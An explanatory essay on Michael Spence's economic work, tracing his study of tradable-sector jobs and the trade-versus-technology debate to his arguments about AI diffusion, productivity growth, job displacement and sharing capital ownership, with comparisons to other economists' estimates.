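The non-tradable sector created nearly 98 percent of the 27.3 million new jobs. Government and health care alone added 10.4 million, and value added per job fell in both. In the tradable sector, manufacturing lost about 4.4 million jobs and agriculture about half a million, but gains across tradable service industries slightly outweighed these losses. Computer systems design alone added just over a million. The first version of the study showed a smaller increase in value added per tradable job (44 percent, according to RealClearMarkets' *Is Capitalism Failing the Middle Class?* (2011)) but the same overall pattern.

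Spence and Hlatshwayo explained it by how companies divide up production. Assembly and other low-value steps had moved to poorer countries, while design, research and marketing stayed. The remaining jobs paid well but were fewer, and middle-income workers had to look for work in the non-tradable sector, where incomes were stagnating. They saw the problem as who gained and who lost, not as a market failure, since companies were putting each step where it was cheapest. They rejected protectionism and suggested public investment in education, research and infrastructure.

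They also predicted that government and health care could not keep absorbing workers at this pace, and said major employment problems were certain in the near future. Binder (2013) gives figures from the same method showing that the tradable sector had a net loss of 1.2 million jobs from 1991 to 2011, a period that includes the recession. But US unemployment fell from about 9 percent in 2011 to under 4 percent in 2019, so the shortage of jobs did not last. Their concern about job quality does not depend on that prediction.

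### Trade or technology?

Spence took the argument to a wider audience in *Foreign Affairs* that summer. The economist Robert Lawrence replied in the same magazine that Spence had blamed the wrong cause. *Productivity Is the Reason* (Lawrence, 2011) argued that jobs had disappeared because workers had become more productive, and that policymakers who followed Spence would make a mistake.

This is hard to settle from the study's figures. Suppose a company employs ten designers who each add $150,000 of value and ten assemblers who each add $50,000, so the average is $100,000 per worker. If it moves assembly abroad, the average rises to $150,000. If it replaces the assemblers with machines and its total value added stays the same, the average rises to $200,000. In both cases, the company cuts ten jobs and its average value added per worker rises.

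The totals do differ, because moving assembly abroad cuts the company's value added at home from $2 million to $1.5 million. In most of American manufacturing, total value added rose while jobs fell. That seems to favor Lawrence, but Spence and Hlatshwayo argued that the work left in America had also grown by selling to expanding markets abroad, which would raise the total too. Changes in what companies sell can also affect value added per job. In the car industry it rose by 133 percent, partly because American companies began selling more light trucks, which were more profitable.

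In his reply, excerpted in NYU Stern's *An op-ed by Nobel Laureate Prof. Michael Spence on manufacturing globalization*, Spence agreed with Lawrence that powerful technological forces were at work but maintained that "globalization is increasingly making its mark." A 2012 review by Haskel, Lawrence and two colleagues found only mixed evidence that trade had widened the gap between more and less skilled workers. Because Lawrence co-wrote it, the review is not an independent assessment of the dispute.

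The argument that automation explains the lost manufacturing jobs also has a weakness, and Houseman (2018) challenged it in *Is Automation Really to Blame for Lost Manufacturing Jobs?* In electronics, for example, value added per job rose by 5,640 percent in Spence and Hlatshwayo's figures, mostly because statisticians valued the computers of 1990 at the far lower prices of 2005. A job that added about $52,000 in 1990 at the prices of the time therefore counts as only about $4,000. Much of the measured gain comes from computers getting better and cheaper, which is poor evidence that machines replaced the people who made them.

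## How did his work on growth lead him to AI, and what does he argue about it?

In 2011, Spence and Robert Lawrence disagreed about whether globalization or technology was causing Americans to lose factory jobs. Three years later, Spence wrote that automation was becoming a more powerful force than globalization, even in the countries that had gained those jobs. Automation threatened the path to growth he had studied, since many poor countries had begun to grow by offering cheap labor.

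### From globalization to automation

In 2014, Spence wrote *New World Order* for *Foreign Affairs* with Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, who study digital technology at MIT. *New World Order* called offshoring "only a way station on the road to automation." Its example was Foxconn, which employed more than a million people to assemble Apple products and other electronics but was adding robots. Once wages matter less, companies can put factories near their customers, and poor countries lose one of their most reliable ways to attract investment.

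Brynjolfsson and his colleagues doubted that the owners of machines would keep gaining as a group, even though labor's share of American national income had fallen from an average of 64.3 percent between 1947 and 2000 to 57.8 percent by late 2010. Software costs almost nothing to copy, and cheap copies reduce the value of what others already own. They expected the biggest rewards to go to a few people with new ideas. Fourteen people created Instagram and sold it for nearly $750 million, months after the bankruptcy of Kodak, which had once employed 145,000.

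By 2022, Spence was paying more attention to machine learning. Earlier software could do only tasks that someone could describe step by step, such as bookkeeping. Nobody could write down complete rules for recognizing a face, but a computer could learn to do it from millions of examples. In *Automation, Augmentation, Value Creation & the Distribution of Income & Wealth* (2022), Spence expected machine learning to affect work at every income level, from sewing clothes to scientific research. He distinguished automation, in which a machine replaces a worker in a task, from augmentation, in which it makes the worker more productive. The same machine can do both by taking over one task and leaving the worker more time for the rest.

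He also explained how automation can trap workers in lower-paid jobs. People who lose middle-income jobs first look for similar ones, then take what they can get quickly, often at lower pay, so the damage appears more in incomes than in unemployment. Retraining can help them recover some of the lost income, but it takes time and money, and they now have less money. Spence had already argued in a newspaper column that policymakers must reduce inequality for workers to adapt (Spence (2021), in *Winners and losers in the digital transformation of work*). In 2022 he admitted that nobody knew how much of the workforce could retrain successfully.

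Generative AI made him more hopeful. In *The Coming AI Economic Revolution*, a 2023 Foreign Affairs article written with James Manyika of Google, he presented AI as a possible remedy for slow growth. They argued that language models could help with medicine, law and other expert work that earlier software had barely affected. They cited a study of customer-service workers in which an AI assistant raised productivity by 14 percent on average, and by much more among inexperienced workers. The study is good evidence about one kind of job, but not about a whole economy. They also cited an estimate by the McKinsey Global Institute, which Manyika used to lead, that generative AI could add more than $4 trillion a year to the world economy.

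*Permacrisis*, also from 2023, placed this hope in a wider account of the world's economic problems. In CF40's *Interview With Michael Spence* (2024), Spence described the book's view that new technologies could help poor countries grow, make growth sustainable and revive productivity in rich countries, but that shocks and geopolitical tensions would probably outweigh these benefits at first.

### The argument for faster growth

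Spence (2024), in *AI's Promise for the Global Economy*, an essay for the IMF's magazine, gave the fullest version of the argument and added a date. It begins with three limits on what the world can produce:

- Countries with more than 75 percent of world output have aging populations, so their workforces are growing slowly or shrinking.
- Companies are spreading their suppliers across more countries to protect themselves from wars, pandemics and trade restrictions. This costs more than buying wherever is cheapest.
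- American productivity growth fell from 1.68 percent a year in 1998–2007 to 0.38 percent in 2010–2019, and most other advanced economies did worse.

When production can't keep up with demand, prices rise. Central banks then keep interest rates high, which makes investment more expensive. AI could help production catch up by letting each worker produce more. A smaller workforce could support more retirees, and over time the extra output could bring down inflation and interest rates.

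But Spence thinks this will happen only if AI spreads to all sectors and to companies of every size. Suppose the industries that adopt AI produce a third of the economy's output. If AI makes them 6 percent more productive and the rest stays the same, productivity across the economy rises only 2 percent. Spence (2025) writes in *Can AI Deliver Broad-Based Prosperity?* that almost 80 percent of American workers are in non-tradable services such as government, education, hospitality and construction. Productivity growth in these services was close to zero in the 2010s. Small companies may also lack the money to experiment.

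Earlier digital tools spread unevenly, so Spence does not trust the market to spread AI by itself. He wants governments to support access, competition and training without picking winning companies. In a May 2026 talk, he praised China and Singapore for making the spread of AI a national goal. He also guaranteed that if the rollout is slow, productivity will not surge, or at least not as fast as people hope (Tan, in *AI's impact on jobs won't be clear-cut, says Nobel laureate Michael Spence*).

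Some historical evidence supports his argument. An article in the IMF's magazine, IMF (2025), cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that steam power raised British productivity substantially only after 1830, some sixty years after James Watt patented his improved engine. Until then, the industries that used steam were too small a part of the economy to raise overall productivity much.

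In the 2024 essay, Spence guessed that AI might start to have meaningful effects on labor productivity by the end of the decade. He stressed that this was only a guess, based on current patterns of investment. He told CF40 that science would benefit sooner, because researchers can pick up a new tool without building a new business model or retraining a workforce.

### Which countries will benefit?

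Spence expects a few countries to develop most new AI over the next decade, because development takes talent, scale and expensive computers, but using AI is easier. He told MBZUAI that he would not be surprised if China adopted it faster than many rich countries. After a trip to Kazakhstan, where he found people enthusiastic about AI, he argued that emerging economies could cheaply adapt existing tools for finance, health care and education (Spence (2025), in *Why emerging economies are embracing artificial intelligence*). For example, a lender can use digital records to assess an applicant with no formal credit history.

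This is consistent with his warnings about robots and cheap labor, which apply mainly to the poorest countries. Middle-income countries have mostly moved beyond labor-intensive factories, so they have less to lose. The poorest were counting on such factories for jobs and exports, and in 2022 Spence did not know whether anything could replace them. Two years later he told CF40 that catching up might be too hard for low-income countries, although he blamed climate shocks and exhausted budgets rather than AI.

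### Why replaceable tasks do not equal lost jobs

Many forecasts of job losses start by adding up the tasks that AI could do. Spence told Khanna that this is worth doing "so long as you don't stop there." Higher productivity lowers costs, competition lowers prices, and people may then buy more.

Suppose 100 software engineers each write one program a year, and each program sells for $100,000. Then AI lets each engineer write two a year. If the price falls to $50,000, the number of jobs depends on how many more programs people buy. Someone who only counted tasks would miss those extra sales and expect half the engineers to lose their jobs.

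| Programs sold at the new price | Engineers needed | Total spending |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | $5 million |
| 150 | 75 | $7.5 million |
| 200 | 100 | $10 million |
| 300 | 150 | $15 million |

Employment stays the same if total spending does, which happens when the elasticity of demand (how strongly sales respond to price) is one. If the elasticity is below one, jobs disappear. Spence expects this in fields such as media copywriting, but he is not sure about software, because whole economies now run on it.

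Counting the tasks AI can do isn't enough to predict job losses, but they remain possible even when demand is elastic. A company with little competition may keep its prices up, so sales won't grow. If AI made each engineer twenty times as productive, customers would have to buy twenty times as many programs to save every job. And if AI could write additional programs without any engineers, higher demand would not create work for them.

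Spence told CF40 in 2024 that he did not foresee a massive loss of jobs overall. By May 2026 he was more guarded. According to Tan, he said nobody knew whether there would be enough jobs, though there would certainly be disruption. Simon Johnson, an economist who shared the Nobel Prize in 2024, is more worried and thinks AI will probably replace many people in routine work, including early-career white-collar workers (Wong (2026), in *Nobel laureate Simon Johnson on the AI race and China's 'over-automation' problem*).

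Even if new jobs eventually replace the old ones, workers need time to move into them. Spence warned in 2025 that workers could lose bargaining power in the meantime. He proposed that the United States create more jobs during the transition by rebuilding its infrastructure, which it needs to do anyway.

### Tools that help workers

Developers often test AI by comparing it with people, which encourages companies to replace them with it. Brynjolfsson calls this the Turing trap, after Alan Turing's proposal to test whether a machine could pass for a human. Spence supports Brynjolfsson and Andreas Haupt's proposal that developers test how well people and AI solve problems together. He would also direct public research money toward AI that augments human work and give private developers incentives to build it.

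Johnson similarly calls for AI that makes human skills and expertise more valuable, in a report with Daron Acemoglu and David Autor that Conversable Economist's *Can AI Tools Be Pro-Worker* (2026) summarizes. But an assistant that helps beginners perform like experts may make expertise less valuable. Spence has raised the related possibility that AI could spread expertise widely and change what specialized knowledge is worth (Spence (2025), in *Adam Smith at 250*). Patients might gain from this even if specialists lost income, so augmentation does not protect every worker.

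### Overinvestment and regulation

When Khanna asked whether AI was a bubble, Spence answered, "A little bit." Companies and countries would rather invest too much than risk coming third, so each has a reason to overspend even if all would be better off spending less. Meta planned to invest up to $135 billion in 2026, nearly twice its 2025 investment. Spence thinks the bubble could deflate if a major security incident led to severe regulation, or if AI developers' revenue grew too slowly. He also points out that Amazon and Google came out of the internet bubble, so investors can lose money on a technology that turns out to be valuable.

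Spence told Khanna that nationalizing critical AI infrastructure was "probably a bad idea," especially now, because governments are not good at managing rapid innovation. But he accepted that parts of that infrastructure could become regulated utilities. He also wants treaties on the most destructive uses of AI, such as autonomous weapons and cyberattacks.

In July 2026, Spence signed a statement with more than 200 other experts, including Acemoglu and Johnson, according to Reuters' *Nobel laureates among more than 200 experts urging action* (2026). They warned that AI could change the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and in far less time. They called for more research and for new policies and institutions to deal with risks such as large-scale job losses. This sounds more urgent than Spence's usual account of slow adoption, but the two are compatible if "slow" means ten or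 twenty years, which is still fast compared with the spread of steam power.

Spence's advice to spread AI throughout the economy would also bring customers to Google, which he advises. He held these views before Google announced his role, but by then he had already written the 2023 essay with one of its executives. Some of his other positions, including his criticism of overinvestment and his openness to utility regulation, are less convenient for the company.

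### A share of the capital

In 2014, Spence and his co-authors doubted that owners of capital would keep gaining at workers' expense. By 2026 he expected AI to make the economy much more capital-intensive, and he worried that income would keep moving from workers to owners. The two views are closer than they seem, because people with valuable ideas are often paid in company shares, which makes them owners of capital too.

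The fall in labor's share that the 2014 essay described came long before generative AI. A further fall would fit his concern, but it would not by itself show that AI caused it.

The richest tenth of Americans hold about two-thirds of the country's net worth, while the poorest half hold about 2.5 percent. Spence told Khanna that a universal basic income might not be a bad idea, but it would only guarantee a minimum income, and most people would be left with that minimum while a few captured the wealth. He would rather give everyone a stake in the economy. Governments could take a share of the returns on capital and redistribute it, or open an account for each child at birth and invest the money in something like a stock-index fund.

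Such accounts would work slowly. If $5,000 grew by 5 percent a year after inflation, it would be worth about $13,000 when the child turned 20 and $93,000 at 60. Today's adults, who may lose their jobs in the next few years, would get nothing from the accounts and would need help from the redistributed returns or some other source.

### Will the productivity surge come?

Acemoglu reached a much lower estimate in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He assumed that AI could affect about 20 percent of tasks, and that using it would be profitable for 23 percent of those within ten years. That leaves 4.6 percent of all tasks. If AI cuts their cost by about 14.4 percent, the total gain is 0.046 × 0.144, or roughly 0.66 percent over the whole decade. That is less than 0.07 percentage points a year. (His measure was total factor productivity, which counts capital as well as labor. Output per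 hour could rise somewhat more if companies also invest more.)

Spence's point about diffusion matters a great deal in this calculation. If companies used AI for all of the 20 percent, the gain would be more than four times as large, about 2.9 percent. But even that is only 0.3 percentage points a year, so a surge would also require AI to do more kinds of work or save more on each kind. Acemoglu's inputs are probably too low now, because he took them from studies of much weaker AI systems than today's.

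The view of Philippe Aghion, another Nobel laureate, is closer to Spence's. He estimates that automating tasks will add at least 0.68 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade, and that AI's help in producing new ideas could bring the total to 1.08 (陈 (2026), in *诺奖得主阿吉翁：AI有望使生产率增速每年提高1.08个百分点*). He says the result will depend on competition, education and labor-market policy. His estimate is more than ten times Acemoglu's, so economists' models do not yet settle much about AI's effect on growth.

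Christopher Pissarides, who won the prize in 2010, doubts that AI will return Western economies to their earlier high productivity growth. In July 2026 he said he saw almost no evidence that AI had raised productivity, according to TechNews' *諾貝爾獎經濟學家潑冷水* (2026). Spence guessed in 2024 only that effects might start to appear by the end of the decade, so Pissarides's observation doesn't refute him.

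Spence has since made his forecast harder to test by telling Khanna that much of AI's benefit may not appear in national income statistics for years. If AI gives patients better care and doctors more free time, GDP may hardly change. GDP also leaves out most of the value of free services such as search engines. Khanna's other example, that the data treat all $1,500 computers alike, is wrong for the United States, as the electronics figures in Spence's study with Hlatshwayo show.

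Unmeasured gains are plausible, but economists have used them to explain disappointing productivity before. Chad Syverson tested that explanation in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown* (2017). If statisticians were missing the benefits of digital technology, countries that used more of it should have had larger measured slowdowns. He found no such pattern, and the likely value of free digital services was far too small to account for the slowdown.

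If measured productivity is still weak in 2030, Spence could say that AI had spread too slowly or that its gains were not being measured. Both explanations can be checked. If AI spread too slowly, the companies and sectors that used it most should still have pulled ahead. If the gains were not being measured, patients should be healthier, or people should have more free time. Without evidence of either kind, the better conclusion would be that he had expected too much.
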